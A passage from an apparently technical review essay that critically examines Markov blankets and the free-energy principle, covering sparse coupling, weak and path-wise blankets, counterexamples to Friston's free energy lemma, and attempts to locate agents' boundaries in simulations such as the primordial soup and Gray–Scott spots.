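Sparsity alone does not remove a local common cause. Suppose a thousand radiators each heat their own pair of rooms, one counted as external and the other as internal. There are a million ways to choose one external and one internal room, and in 99.9 per cent of them the two rooms are independent. But the two rooms that share a radiator still have a partial correlation of 0.2 in each of the thousand pairs. Given the radiators, the total information that the internal rooms carry about the external ones is a thousand times greater than with one radiator. These are also the pairs that face each other across the boundary, where a blanket is supposed to make internal and external states conditionally independent. The example is linear, so it does not refute the sparse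 coupling conjecture, which concerns nonlinear systems, but it shows that having many variables and few connections is not enough to produce a Markov blanket.

In *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, Sakthivadivel (2022) responded by relaxing the definition. He agrees that requiring an exact blanket is too strict for most physical systems, because anything complex exchanges material with its surroundings. He adds up Heins and Da Costa's sums over all pairs of internal and external variables and calls the total the blanket index. The index is zero for an exact blanket and small for a weak Markov blanket.

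His physical argument is that a system's existence depends on a few slowly changing quantities, which must stay distinct from the environment. Fast exchanges across the boundary average out at this slower timescale, so most entries of Q are effectively zero there. For a class of systems that already has some of this sparsity, he argues that the probability that weak blankets exist approaches 1 as the number of variables grows.

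Others have cited this result in stronger terms. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets, and that the critics' examples show only that blankets are rare in small systems. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, writes that the sparse coupling conjecture "has been proven mathematically". He adds that the proof uses a softened definition of a blanket, and says the index measures where a system lies between perfectly blanketed and densely coupled.

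An index of that kind can shrink while the dependence it measures grows. Suppose the entries of Q and H are drawn at random from −1, 0 and 1. A sum of 900 products then has a typical size of about 20, or about 2 per cent of its maximum of 900. With 90,000 products, the typical size rises to about 200, but this is only about 0.2 per cent of the maximum. A Markov blanket requires the sum itself to be zero. The thousand radiators also fit Sakthivadivel's conjecture about weak blankets in one respect, since the conjecture requires independence in most pairs of variables rather than all of them.

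His result therefore supports a more modest claim, that in a large, already sparse system, most internal variables carry little information about most external ones. The derivation needs more than this, because its free energy compares the agent's belief with p(η | b), on the grounds that μ adds no information about η once b is known. If μ does add information, a theorist who relies on a weak blanket has to show how much this affects the conclusion.

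Programs that look for blankets in data do not show whether sparse coupling produces them either. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* describes an algorithm that summarises a large system using a few hidden variables. The algorithm assumes that these variables have blanket structure and that each observed element follows just one of them. It labels each element as internal, external or blanket, and does not allow an element to change directly from internal to external. These assumptions make the search manageable, because the number of possible blankets grows very quickly with the size of the system. But they also mean that the algorithm would look for a blanket whether or not sparse coupling had produced one.

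### Conditioning on histories

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, a commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues, that we should expect organisms to violate the blanket condition. If the condition held, internal and external states could share no more information than the sensory and active states contain at that moment. Memory lets them share more. In their example, a friend gives you a phone number on a piece of paper, and you memorise it and put the paper in a box. The number is now in your head and in the box, but not in your sensory or active states.

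They trace the problem to confusing Pearl's networks with diagrams of a perception–action loop, to which his theorems don't apply. To use the theorems, one has to unroll the loop by giving each variable a separate node at each moment, as with the thermostat. In the unrolled graph, the present internal and external states have common ancestors. Conditioning on the present blanket state doesn't screen these off, but conditioning on the blanket's entire history does, apart from any dependence between the starting states.

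One can prove this by writing down the probability of a whole history. Divide time into short steps. If the noise on each group of variables is independent, the probability of the next state is a product of four factors, and sparse coupling limits what each can depend on:

p(η′ | η, b) × p(s′ | η, b) × p(a′ | b, μ) × p(μ′ | b, μ)

Here a prime marks the value at the next step. The probability of a history is the probability of the starting state multiplied by these factors for every step. Suppose that the starting values of η, b and μ are independent. Then one can collect everything that involves η into a function G, everything that involves μ into a function K, and put the starting probability of b in either:

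p(history) = G(history of η, history of b) × K(history of μ, history of b)

No factor contains both η and μ. Once the history of b is fixed, G depends only on the history of η and K only on the history of μ, so the two histories are independent. Sparse coupling therefore gives a path-wise blanket. As the steps get shorter, multiplying these factors becomes adding the four terms of the action described in the last section. Virgo and colleagues state their result for discrete time and expect it to carry over to continuous time. They also point out that if a system forgets its starting state, a long enough history makes any dependence between the starting values irrelevant.

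For the radiator, the history of b fixes A, and all that remains in each room is its own noise. In the tank, which has no path-wise blanket, the factor for the glass, p(b′ | η, b, μ), contains both η and μ. The results for the two systems are opposite:

| Partial correlation of η and μ | Tank | Radiator |
|---|---|---|
| Given b now | 0 | 0.2 |
| Given the history of b up to now | −0.05 | 0 |

### What the repair costs

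A derivation that relies on the path-wise blanket has to use a density over histories, and its synchronisation map has to relate the internal and external states expected given a history. If an observer knows only that the radiator is now 2 degrees above its usual temperature, the best estimate for either room is 1 degree above, with a variance of 5/4. An observer who knows the radiator's whole history would estimate A instead, with a variance of 1. Only conditioning on the history screens off one room from the other, but the free energy in step 5 uses the first posterior, which comes from the steady-state density at a single moment. Virgo and colleagues therefore treat a free-energy principle based on histories as something still to be constructed. The path version of 2022 is an attempt at one.

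Another drawback is that the path-wise blanket follows so easily from its premises that it adds little to them. A theorist who writes the equation for μ without η has already decided that the outside can affect the inside only through b. This is close to what Smithe does when he declares an interface. Whether the equations correctly describe a real object is still an empirical question, but the derivation assumes that boundary and doesn't explain where it comes from.

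The result also depends on the noise being independent. If a heatwave warms both rooms, their temperatures will be correlated even given the radiator's whole history. The modeller then has to add the weather to the blanket or accept that there is no blanket.

If Da Costa's sparse coupling conjecture is right, the steady-state derivation could still be used for large nonlinear systems. The radiator example shows that a small linear system can have a path-wise blanket without an ordinary one, and Sakthivadivel's argument establishes only a weak blanket for most large systems.

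## If there is a blanket, do the internal states perform inference?

The internal states perform inference in one limited sense, which Da Costa and colleagues have proved for Gaussian steady states. If such a system has a Markov blanket and a synchronisation map, the expected internal state given the blanket minimises free energy. Friston's 2013 free energy lemma made a stronger claim, about the internal state at every moment. Biehl and colleagues proved that the lemma is false even for systems with both sparse coupling and a blanket. The internal state at a given moment may be far from the expected one, so the proved result is much weaker than Friston's claim.

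### Solenoidal flow and sensing

Step 4 of the derivation wrote the flow of internal and active states using only the slopes of surprisal in those same states. The full equation for the internal states, after averaging over the external ones, is longer:

f_μ = (Q_μμ − Γ_μμ) ∇_μ ℑ + Q_μa ∇_a ℑ + Q_μs ∇_s ℑ

Here ℑ stands for ℑ(s, a, μ), and the equation for active states has the same form. Friston left out the last two terms in 2013, and only the last one in his 2019 monograph. Biehl and colleagues built a four-variable linear system with sparse coupling and a blanket in which neither shortened equation gives the right flow. Anyone who drops these terms therefore has to assume that the solenoidal couplings in them are zero.

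We can see the error in the radiator example from the last section with only one of the rooms. We treat the radiator's temperature, s, as a sensory state and the room's, μ, as an internal state, both measured in degrees from their usual values. There is then no external state to break the blanket. The room's flow is −μ + s, so with the radiator at s = 2, the room warms towards μ = 2. But the slope of surprisal in μ is 0.8μ − 0.4s, so without the solenoidal term, ½∇_s ℑ, the flow would be −0.8μ + 0.4s and the room would move towards μ = 1.

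That coupling of ½ is half the strength of the radiator's influence on the room. Aguilera and colleagues show that in any linear system with weak couplings and noise of unit strength on every variable, the solenoidal coupling Q_μs is likewise half the influence of sensory states on internal states, to first order. Setting Q_μs to zero therefore also removes that influence, at least to first order.

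Biehl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that couplings are weak. Suppose that no solenoidal flow links different kinds of state, as Friston assumed in 2013. In a linear system J = (Q − Γ)H, so the influences between sensory and internal states are

J_sμ = (Q_ss − Γ_ss) H_sμ

J_μs = (Q_μμ − Γ_μμ) H_μs

Sparse coupling requires J_sμ to be zero, because internal states do not directly influence sensory states. If noise acts on every variable, this is possible only if H_sμ is zero. H is symmetric, so H_μs is zero too, and so is J_μs. Sensory states then have no direct influence on internal states, and by the same argument active states have none on external states. The states form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal, with influence running both ways along each link. In such a thermostat, the thermometer could affect the circuit only through the heater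 switch. Biehl and colleagues doubt that "sensory" and "active" are still meaningful names.

*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* treats the chain as a special case that may be very common where forces act over short distances. In Friston's cell, for example, the actin filaments lie between the membrane and the interior. The reply's general form also allows solenoidal coupling between internal and active states, as in the pacemaker circuits that drive breathing. It allows the same kind of coupling between external and sensory states, as when an eardrum vibrates with the air.

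This restores some sensing, since J_μs is now Q_μa H_as. But the direct influence of sensory on active states is (Q_aa − Γ_aa) H_as, so if that influence is zero, J_μs is also zero. The thermometer could affect the circuit only if it also moved the switch directly. The effect on the circuit would also be weak, because it is a product of two couplings. If the other couplings are about 0.1, it is about 0.01 at most.

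### The free energy lemma and a counterexample

Millidge and colleagues call the free energy lemma perhaps the central postulate of the theory. In its 2013 form, the lemma is that every system of this kind has a belief q_μ(η), which depends only on the internal state, such that internal and active states follow the slope of the free energy F from step 5. F is surprisal plus the KL divergence of the belief from the posterior.

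In the shortened equation of step 4, a and μ already follow the slope of ℑ. If noise acts on every variable, the lemma therefore requires a belief whose KL term adds no slope in a or μ. Friston did not construct such a belief. In his proof, he only discussed what would follow if one existed.

The simplest counterexample that Biehl and colleagues give is, in effect, a thermostat with its wires cut. Four variables decay at rate 1 with independent noise of equal strength (Γ is the identity). The heater setting, a, wanders at random and warms the room:

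dη/dt = −η + ½a + noise

There are no other influences. The thermometer (s) and the circuit (μ) are not connected to the room, the heater or each other. This system has sparse coupling and a Markov blanket, and the shortened equation of step 4 holds exactly for it.

In the steady state, a has variance 1, η has variance 9/8, and their covariance is 1/4. The posterior over η is therefore Gaussian, with mean a/4 and variance 17/16. Let m(μ) be the mean of the belief q_μ. Whatever the shape of q_μ, the slope of the KL term in a is

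(a − 4m(μ)) / 17

The lemma requires this to be zero for every a. But m depends only on μ, so for each internal state the slope is zero at just one heater setting, and no belief satisfies the lemma. For instance, if m is always 0, the slope of F implies that the heater setting decays at rate 18/17, but the true rate is 1.

The lemma has no premise that excludes a disconnected circuit, although nobody would expect such a circuit to infer anything and an error of 6 per cent is small. Biehl and colleagues also show what premise would be needed. In linear systems that obey the shortened equation, a suitable belief can exist only if active states add no information about external states once the other states are known. If there is also a blanket, the posterior then depends only on the sensory states. This is an odd restriction for a theory of action, since it excludes any heater whose setting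 helps to predict the temperature of the room.

The lemma still fails when the solenoidal terms are put back. Biehl and colleagues give further linear systems in which the equations for active and internal states require m to change with μ in contradictory ways. They also extend the counterexample to a later version of the argument, which describes each variable by its value, velocity, acceleration and so on.

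The lemma is trivially true if the belief may depend on the blanket, because we can set q equal to the posterior, which in the example has mean a/4. The KL term is then zero everywhere, and F equals surprisal. This "belief" is what an outside observer could infer from the heater setting, and the circuit plays no part in it.

Statisticians often leave the observed data out of the notation for q, and Biehl and colleagues mention that Friston may have followed that convention. The convention is harmless when the data stay fixed while one adjusts the belief. In the blanket derivation, however, the blanket states serve as the data, and they change continuously, partly because the internal states change the active states.

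### A constant error is still an error

Even if a suitable belief exists, it does not follow that the KL divergence is at its minimum or that the belief equals the posterior. Friston argued in 2013 that both follow because the slopes of the divergence must vanish.

Biehl and colleagues show this with a chain of four variables, η, s, a and μ, in which neighbours influence each other with strength ½ in both directions. Its posterior over η is Gaussian with mean s/2 and variance 1. Now let the belief be a Gaussian with variance 1 and a fixed mean m, whatever the internal state. The divergence is

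KL = ½(m − s/2)²

Neither a nor μ appears in this formula, so the slopes with respect to both are zero and the free energy lemma holds. Yet the belief never responds to anything. With m = 0, the divergence is 0.5 when s is 2 and 12.5 when s is 10. With m = 100, it is 5,000 even when s is 0. Changing a or μ cannot reduce the divergence, because it does not depend on them. Even when a divergence does have a minimum, that minimum is zero only if the posterior is one of the available beliefs.

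In their 2020 reply, Friston, Da Costa and Parr call this observation unremarkable and argue that the size of the divergence doesn't matter. If F exceeds surprisal by the same amount everywhere, the two have the same slopes and so describe the same motion. They then offer two readings. In exact inference, the belief is stipulated to be the posterior, which makes the divergence zero but doesn't specify how internal states encode the belief. In approximate inference, the belief is given a chosen form, usually a Gaussian, and some divergence is accepted, which they concede is not guaranteed to be constant. They take the free-energy principle to claim only that self-organisation can "always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that it minimises variational free energy.

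A constant gap is harmless if one only wants to know whether the slope of F gives the right flow. But getting the flow right does not establish that the internal states represent anything outside them, because a belief with m = 100 passes the same test. The exact reading avoids this problem only by assuming the equality that the lemma was supposed to prove.

The reply's better defence is that in the newer versions the expected internal state carries the belief, not the momentary one. Friston, Da Costa and Parr say the counterexamples can be discounted because they don't account for this. Biehl and colleagues agree that the counterexamples don't affect the newer version, but call it a different proposal. In the cut thermostat, for example, the expected internal state is 0 for every heater setting, while the expected room temperature is a/4, so there is no synchronisation map and the newer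 version doesn't apply.

### The average flow and the flow of the average

Using expected states creates a new difficulty, which Aguilera and colleagues identified. Given a blanket state, one can calculate two rates of change for the external states, and they are easy to confuse.

The average flow given the blanket is the mean rate of change whenever the blanket is in a given state. The movement of the most likely state is the rate at which the best estimate of the external state shifts as the blanket changes. (For Gaussian densities, the most likely state and the expected state are the same.) The free energy argument concerns the average flow, while a claim that beliefs follow a free-energy slope concerns the movement of the most likely state. Aguilera and colleagues point out that Friston's 2019 monograph uses the same symbol for both.

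The radiator and its room show how far apart they can be, if the room is now external and the radiator is an active state. When the radiator is at 2, the room is at 1 on average, and the hotter radiator warms it at rate 1. But the best estimate of the room's temperature is always half the radiator's. The radiator is cooling at an average rate of 2, so the estimate falls at rate 1. Here are both rates for three systems, each with its blanket at 2:

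| External state and blanket | Average flow given the blanket | Average movement of the most likely state |
|---|---|---|
| Room heated by a radiator | +1 | −1 |
| Air around the water tank, with the glass as blanket | 0 | −0.5 |
| Room measured by a thermometer that it influences with strength 0.1 | −0.0995 | −0.0990 |

The tank is a particularly awkward case because it has an exact blanket and no solenoidal flow. Its average flow given the blanket is zero at every glass temperature, so the flow does not reflect any change in the most likely air temperature.

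The two rates nearly agree for the thermometer because it measures the room without heating it. For linear systems with weak couplings, Aguilera and colleagues find that the rates match, to first order, only if the blanket does not influence the external states and there is no noise. In this narrow case, an agent can observe its environment but not affect it, and a stable linear system without noise settles at a point, so there is nothing to infer.

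They also ran two simulations, each with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable. They chose the couplings at random from +0.1 and −0.1, except where the wiring fixed them at zero or forced them to be symmetric. They compared the true most likely external state with a second variable that they moved along the average flow.

The first simulation used a noise amplitude of 0.1 and the symmetric two-layer blanket, which meets the derivation's conditions. The second variable drifted in a random walk, while the true one did not. The other simulation used a ring, removed the blanket's influence on the external states and cut the noise to 0.001. The two variables still separated because small errors accumulated. This makes the test hard, since any error in a rate grows when summed over time. But the opposite signs in the radiator example don't depend on accumulation and are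 the more serious problem.

### Inference "on average"

The 2020 reply had already said that the interpretation as inference holds "only in expectation — or on average", like the averages neuroscientists take over repeated stimuli. Aguilera and colleagues answer with a comparison from evolution. A population may on average maximise some measure of fitness, but this is little help in predicting what one organism will do, because that depends on the organism's own history. They add a two-variable example in which the system spirals towards zero while the average flow of one variable, given the other, points away from zero.

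The comparison with repeated stimuli is also inexact. Suppose an experimenter suddenly heats the radiator to 2 many times, always with the room at its usual temperature, and averages the results. At the moment of heating, the room is at 0, though its expected temperature given a radiator at 2 is 1. One unit of time later, the radiator and room both average 0.74, though the expected room temperature given the radiator is 0.37. The averages differ from the steady-state expectation because they depend on how long ago the heating took place, while the expectation depends only on the radiator's current temperature. They would agree if the room adjusted almost instantly. Perhaps some neurons do adjust fast enough relative to their inputs, but that is a further assumption about timescales.

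Da Costa and colleagues ran simulations of this general kind, starting linear systems from an improbable blanket state and averaging over many runs. In a system with two external, two blanket and two internal variables, the average free energy fell steadily. In a smaller system, solenoidal flow first carried a sample run into a region where its predictions were inaccurate, although it also made the system settle faster. They note that average free energy can rise temporarily when solenoidal flow dominates, and that it oscillates in a system with no noise. They attribute the overall fall to likely states having low free energy. If so, average free energy would fall in almost anything that relaxes to a steady state, so the fall is weak evidence of inference.

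### The result for stationary processes

The theorem about expected states holds. With the belief defined as in step 5, the KL term is zero when μ equals its expected value given the blanket. For a fixed blanket state, a Gaussian density p(b, μ) also peaks at the expected μ, so −log p(b, μ) is lowest there. Both parts of F are therefore lowest at the expected μ. A similar argument shows that the expected active and internal states, given the sensory states, also minimise F.

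The theorem of Da Costa and colleagues covers many systems, because it requires a Gaussian steady state but allows nonlinear equations of motion. It shows that a theorist who knows the whole density can assign beliefs to internal states so that the expected internal state always gets the correct belief. The proof does not use time, so it would hold equally well for unrelated snapshots drawn from the same density, and it therefore cannot show that anything in the system carries out a process of inference.

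Aguilera and colleagues point out that a linear system can have a synchronisation map without a Markov blanket, so such a map isn't evidence of a boundary. For example, the radiator with two rooms has no blanket, but the expected temperature of each room is half the radiator's, so the map is σ(μ) = μ.

The water tank has a blanket and a map, and meets every condition of the theorem. With the noise level first given for it, the air temperature has a variance of 0.75. One can then compare several ways of estimating that temperature:

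| Estimate of the air temperature | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always its usual value | 0.75 |
| The centre of the water's "belief", which is the water's temperature now | 1.00 |
| One third of the water's temperature now | 0.67 |
| The expected water temperature, given the glass | 0.50 |

At each moment, the theorem assigns the water a belief about the air that is, on average, a worse guide than no measurement at all. Only the expected water temperature predicts the air temperature well, and it is computed from the temperature of the glass. Biehl and colleagues point out more generally that the new belief parameter is a function of sensory and active states alone, and conclude that it is unclear how far the internal states, as opposed to the blanket, encode anything. If the blanket condition holds, the internal states cannot predict what lies outside better than the blanket does.

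The 2022 path version avoids expected states because it concerns only the most likely paths. Da Costa says in his thesis that its main limitation is the assumption of white noise, which has no memory. He calls that assumption "not fit for purpose" for complex biological systems above the molecular scale, where the noise usually comes from other systems with their own dynamics. A treatment of noise with memory exists, but he describes it as less rigorous.

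The theorem is also hard to reconcile with step 4, because of the problem that double glazing poses for a synchronisation map. If a linear system has sparse coupling and a blanket, and the equation of step 4 is exact, then there can be no solenoidal coupling between sensory states and either internal or active states, and J_sμ reduces to (Q_ss − Γ_ss) H_sμ. Sparse coupling makes J_sμ zero, so H_sμ is also zero. The expected internal state given the blanket then depends only on the active states, as the water's expected state depends only on the inner pane. Such an agent can therefore satisfy steps 4 and 5 together only if its senses give no information about the outside beyond what its own actions already give.

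## Does a Markov blanket pick out the agent?

A Markov blanket does not pick out an agent by itself. A system with one blanket usually has many, and the definition applies equally to a blanket around a cell and one around half the cell. Researchers who use blankets to locate agents therefore add a rule for choosing one blanket, such as taking the most tightly connected cluster or the simplest description of the whole system. In 2026 John Pearson tested whether the visible edge of a lifelike structure is a blanket at all. The simulated chemical spots in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* grow, compete and divide, but conditioning on the boundary variables he tried did not make the inside and outside independent.

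### Choosing a cell in the primordial soup

Friston's 2013 soup of 128 particles is the standard example of a blanket that seems to form without anyone putting it there. The particles repel each other at close range and attract each other when their chemistry is in step. Friston recorded their recent chemical influences in a matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j if particle j had influenced particle i, and calculated

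B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

If a vector marks the particles in a group with ones and the rest with zeros, multiplying it by B gives the group's blanket in Pearl's sense. The three terms of B correspond to the particles the group influences (its children), the particles that influence the group (its parents), and the children's other parents.

This works for any group, so Friston needed a rule to choose one. He used the principal eigenvector of B, which gives a particle a high score if it has many connections to other high-scoring particles. The eight highest-scoring particles became the internal ones, which left 38 in the blanket and 82 outside. He called a blanket particle sensory if external particles influenced it, and active if they did not.

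The active particles lay beneath the sensory ones, which reminded Friston of a cell's internal skeleton supporting its membrane. But the labelling rule tends to produce this arrangement whether or not there is anything like a cell. For example, suppose seven identical beads sit in a row, each influences only its neighbours, and the rule is used to select one internal bead. Bead 4 gets the highest score because it is in the middle. Its blanket consists of beads 2, 3, 5 and 6. Beads 2 and 6 are sensory, because beads 1 and 7 influence them, and beads 3 and 5 are active. The active beads therefore lie between the internal bead and the sensory ones, which is the arrangement Friston compared to a cell.

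Friston had also prevented a third of the particles, chosen at random, from influencing the chemistry of the others. He found it interesting that none of these ever appeared among the internal particles. They did drift to the edge of the soup, but the scoring also puts them at a disadvantage, because two of the three terms in B add nothing to the score of a particle that influences nothing.

Bruineberg and colleagues list other choices the modeller made. The matrix records chemical influence but leaves out the forces between particles. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would give a different matrix. The number eight seems mostly arbitrary, and it is unclear whether the soup had reached a steady state when the simulation stopped.

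Friston showed that the cluster's chemistry predicted the movements of some external particles, and he took this as evidence that the cluster perceives its surroundings. The best-predicted particle was the one furthest from the cluster, which he compared to hearing a distant event. But the analysis matched each movement with internal activity from up to 16 seconds before and after it, so the correlation doesn't show that the cluster anticipated the movements. Friston also focused on this one cluster, so we don't know whether eight particles chosen some other way would have predicted the movements as well.

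He acknowledged that a system can have many blankets, and asked what is special about those of living things. He tentatively answered that they have the lowest entropy, because an organism's boundary changes slowly compared with what lies on either side of it. He added that this can't be the whole explanation, since a petrified stone has low entropy too.

### A statistical tool or a physical boundary?

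Bruineberg and colleagues use the soup to argue that researchers have mistaken part of a map for part of the territory. Contour lines appear on a map but not on the mountains it shows. Pearl's blanket was like a contour line, a feature of a graph that statisticians use to identify which variables they can ignore. In the soup, Friston simplified a real chemical system into a model, then reduced the model to a matrix and found the blanket there. Later papers treat the blanket as something the organism has and must preserve to survive.

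Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer can make a patient's leg kick, and so can the patient's own decision to move:

doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons → kick

patient's intention → motor command → spinal neurons

If we treat the motor command as the internal state, its blanket contains the patient's intention (its parent), the spinal neurons (its child) and the doctor's hammer (the other parent of its child), which makes the hammer part of the patient's boundary.

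This graph leaves out steps, since the hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which excites a nerve. If we add those steps, the nerve replaces the hammer in the blanket. We could keep adding nearer causes, down to the chemicals at the final synapse, so the location of the boundary depends on how finely someone has drawn the graph. Equations of motion have the same problem, because sparse coupling also puts whatever directly influences the internal states into the blanket.

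Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants Markov blankets to mark real boundaries needs a reason to prefer one model of the system over the others. Once there is such a reason, it is unclear what the blanket adds. Selecting only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy doesn't help much, because too many systems qualify. Researchers have described a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, as minimising free energy, and have modelled the Earth's climate as the planet's Markov blanket.

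Their paper appeared with many commentaries. In one of them, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the warning but reject the sharp division between tool and boundary. A modeller can start with the blanket as a tool and then add features of the boundary, such as the processes by which a cell makes its own membrane. The model gradually becomes a more specific account of how the system works, and the blanket helps to specify the parts of that account that concern boundaries.

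Seth and colleagues also distinguish being a model from having one. An outside observer can treat a Watt governor as a model of its environment, but an animal that predicts its own sensory input is better described as having a model. They suggest that the claim that a system has a model is justified if it leads to predictions one wouldn't otherwise have made. This is a sensible account of how modelling proceeds, but it makes the blanket a way to state a hypothesis about where an agent ends. The evidence for that hypothesis has to come from the features that the modeller adds.

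Two other commentaries are less favourable to the blanket. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that an agent has to represent its own boundary to learn from its actions, as the patient must to tell a deliberate kick from a reflex. This places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". According to *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), even if we accepted Friston blankets as a theoretical construct, they would not do what supporters of the free-energy principle want.

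Some supporters never expected a single boundary. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, argues that the blankets of biological agents are neither unique nor stationary, and takes this to support the view that minds can extend beyond the brain. *The Markov blankets of life* allows an organism's blankets to include parts of its surroundings. One can defend multiple boundaries because a liver cell and the animal it belongs to may both be agents, so a general theory of agents should find more than one. But then the formalism can't settle which boundary is the mind's. Bruineberg and colleagues were attacking a bolder claim, from a 2019 paper by Ramstead and colleagues, that applying the mathematics lets biological systems "carve out their own boundaries".

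### Too many blankets or too few

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Markov Blanket Trick*, deny that the free-energy principle is the general principle its supporters claim. According to Pearson's summary, they object that one can impose a blanket on almost any system after the fact and then redescribe its behaviour as inference, which makes the theory hard to falsify. According to Ramstead's paraphrase, they also object that the principle applies only to systems with blankets, and some interesting systems have none.

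These objections seem to conflict because they use "blanket" in different senses. In the loose sense, a blanket is just the boundary of anything that persists and exchanges material with its surroundings, so almost everything has one. The strict sense requires it to make inside and outside conditionally independent, which a given boundary can fail to do. Pearson draws this distinction and says his results challenge only the strict sense.

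Ramstead replies to the second objection by accepting that the argument is valid but rejecting the premise that interesting systems lack blankets, citing Sakthivadivel's result on weak blankets in large systems. If that result were as strong as he says, it would strengthen the first objection, because having a blanket doesn't distinguish a bacterium from a bucket of water if essentially all large systems have one.

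He also answers an objection to the words "internal" and "external" by suggesting that they be read as "tracking" and "tracked". The state of a person's heart is then external to the brain states that monitor it. This reading makes the terminology consistent, but it separates the blanket further from the organism's skin. The division now depends on which states one takes to be tracking.

### Boundaries that move

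The particles in Friston's simulated soup kept their labels as internal, blanket or external while he followed them. This is convenient in a simulation, but a cell membrane loses molecules and replaces them. Friston excluded candle flames in 2013 because the pattern of interactions in a flame lasts almost no time, and critics have asked why organisms, which also replace their parts, should be different. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) examined the tensions between the free-energy principle and enaction, which treats an organism as a process that continually produces itself. Beck and Ramstead cite them among the critics who doubt that blankets suit systems that vary greatly, are strongly coupled to their environment or exchange matter with it.

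Abram Demski argued in the LessWrong post *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) that attempts to represent agents' boundaries with Markov blankets are bound to fail, because a blanket in a Bayesian network is a fixed set of variables, while an agent can move through space.

Suppose a snail sits on a row of five places. Its body fills one place and its shell fills the places on either side. When its body is at place 2, its shell is at places 1 and 3. When its body is at place 4, its shell is at places 3 and 5, and place 2 is outside the snail. If the variables describe places, no fixed set of them is the snail's boundary in both cases.

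Demski later marked the post "no longer endorsed" and referred readers to a comment. Other readers had pointed out that one can define a blanket by statistical independence alone, without requiring it to be a set of nodes in a particular graph. It could be a function of the variables, such as "the state of the two places next to the snail, wherever the snail is". This allows the blanket to move, but one has to find the snail before calculating the function. A commenter on the post made the same point, that anyone who knows which variables form the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is. The commenter still thought that agents' boundaries are basically blankets, but concluded that the simplest version of the theory doesn't account for the agent's location.

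### Searching for a moving blanket

Beck and Ramstead try to supply this missing part in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They use blankets over histories, which follow from sparse coupling, and accept that blankets are far too common to pick out objects on their own. In a grid where each point influences its neighbours, every point has a blanket at every moment, whatever the grid represents. They say that choosing among these blankets means having to "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself" (the free-energy principle). They add a rule of parsimony, by which the best division into objects is the one that gives the simplest adequate description of the whole system.

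The data are measurements of many small elements over time, for example the positions and velocities of the balls in a Newton's cradle. The algorithm explains them with two kinds of hidden variable:

- Three short lists of numbers, η, b and μ, summarise the environment, the boundary and the object. Each changes linearly over time, with noise, and η and μ influence each other only through b.
- Each element's label (environment, boundary or object) can change from moment to moment, and determines which of the three lists generates that element's measurements.

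The fitting algorithm alternates between finding the most plausible labels given the current estimate of η, b and μ, and re-estimating η, b and μ given those labels. It then adjusts the remaining parameters, such as the strengths of influence, and repeats. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each dataset and kept the run with the highest lower bound on the log probability of the data. This bound is the negative of the variational free energy, so here it is the modeller who minimises free energy, by finding a good description of another system.

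They tested the algorithm on four simulated systems:

| System | What the algorithm labelled as the object | What it labelled as the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | The moving balls | Balls that briefly gain speed in a collision |
| Newton's cradle, second result | The moving ball when it is on the right | The stationary balls |
| Burning fuse | The burning zone | Its front and back edges |
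| Lorenz attractor | The moving point when it is near the left-hand loop | The same point as it crosses between loops |
| Particle Lenia, a model of artificial life | Five objects, including a membrane and a nucleus in different phases | Not a single boundary, since each object has its own |

The fuse gave the best result. A flame keeps no fixed set of particles, yet the algorithm tracked it along the fuse and labelled nothing as the object once the flame went out. Beck and Ramstead also applied an older method with static blankets to the cradle. It identified an object centred on the middle ball regardless of how the balls moved, as Friston's rule does with the row of beads.

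The results are harder to see as a way to find agents. In the cradle's most common solution, the boundary usually contains no balls. The Lorenz system has only one moving point, which is the object at some times and the environment at others, so the system never has both an inside and an outside at once. In the artificial-life simulation, the membrane became a different object when it grew rotating arms. An algorithm that tracked an individual cell would have treated it as the same cell before and after this change.

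With the burning fuse, the roles were also the reverse of what the blanket derivation would suggest. The environment's hidden variable tracked the position of the flame, while the object's own variable mainly tracked the heat released. Beck and Ramstead take this as a reason not to centre every model on the agent, since the equations apply in the same way to both sides of a blanket.

The method assumes that a blanket exists at the level of the hidden variables, and the user sets the maximum number of objects. The version Beck and Ramstead tested also assumes that motion is linear and that the labels change independently of η, b and μ. For these reasons, they say, it divides systems sensibly but isn't reliable for prediction. Some runs gave less sensible answers, such as labelling the burnt part of the fuse as the object, though these scored worse. They claim only that good labels help to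 compress and predict data, not that the objects have any metaphysical significance.

### A test on self-replicating spots

Pearson did not search for the best blanket. He started with structures that look like simple organisms and tested whether their boundaries were blankets. His spots come from the Gray–Scott model, in which two chemicals spread across a surface and react:

∂u/∂t = D_u ∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)

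∂v/∂t = D_v ∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The first term in each equation is diffusion. The chemical u is a kind of food, which flows in at a rate set by F. The chemical v consumes u to make more of itself, and decays at rate F + k. Pearson showed in 1993 that this system produces spots that grow, stretch and divide. At the settings he used in 2026, they also compete for food and die.

To define the spots, a program marked every place where v was above a threshold and located the peaks. It then drew boundaries between neighbouring peaks and merged regions that overlapped too much to be separate spots. Each spot had a radius of about 20 pixels. Its internal state was the average of v in its core, and its external state was the average of v in a 24-pixel-wide ring just outside. For the blanket, Pearson used the net flux of each chemical, which is the net amount that diffusion carries across the boundary.

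The spots are good candidates by Friston's criteria. They last, they interact only at short range, and their boundaries move slowly. A typical spot moved by only 3 per cent of its radius in the time the background took to settle, although in at least one respect the boundary changed no more slowly than its surroundings.

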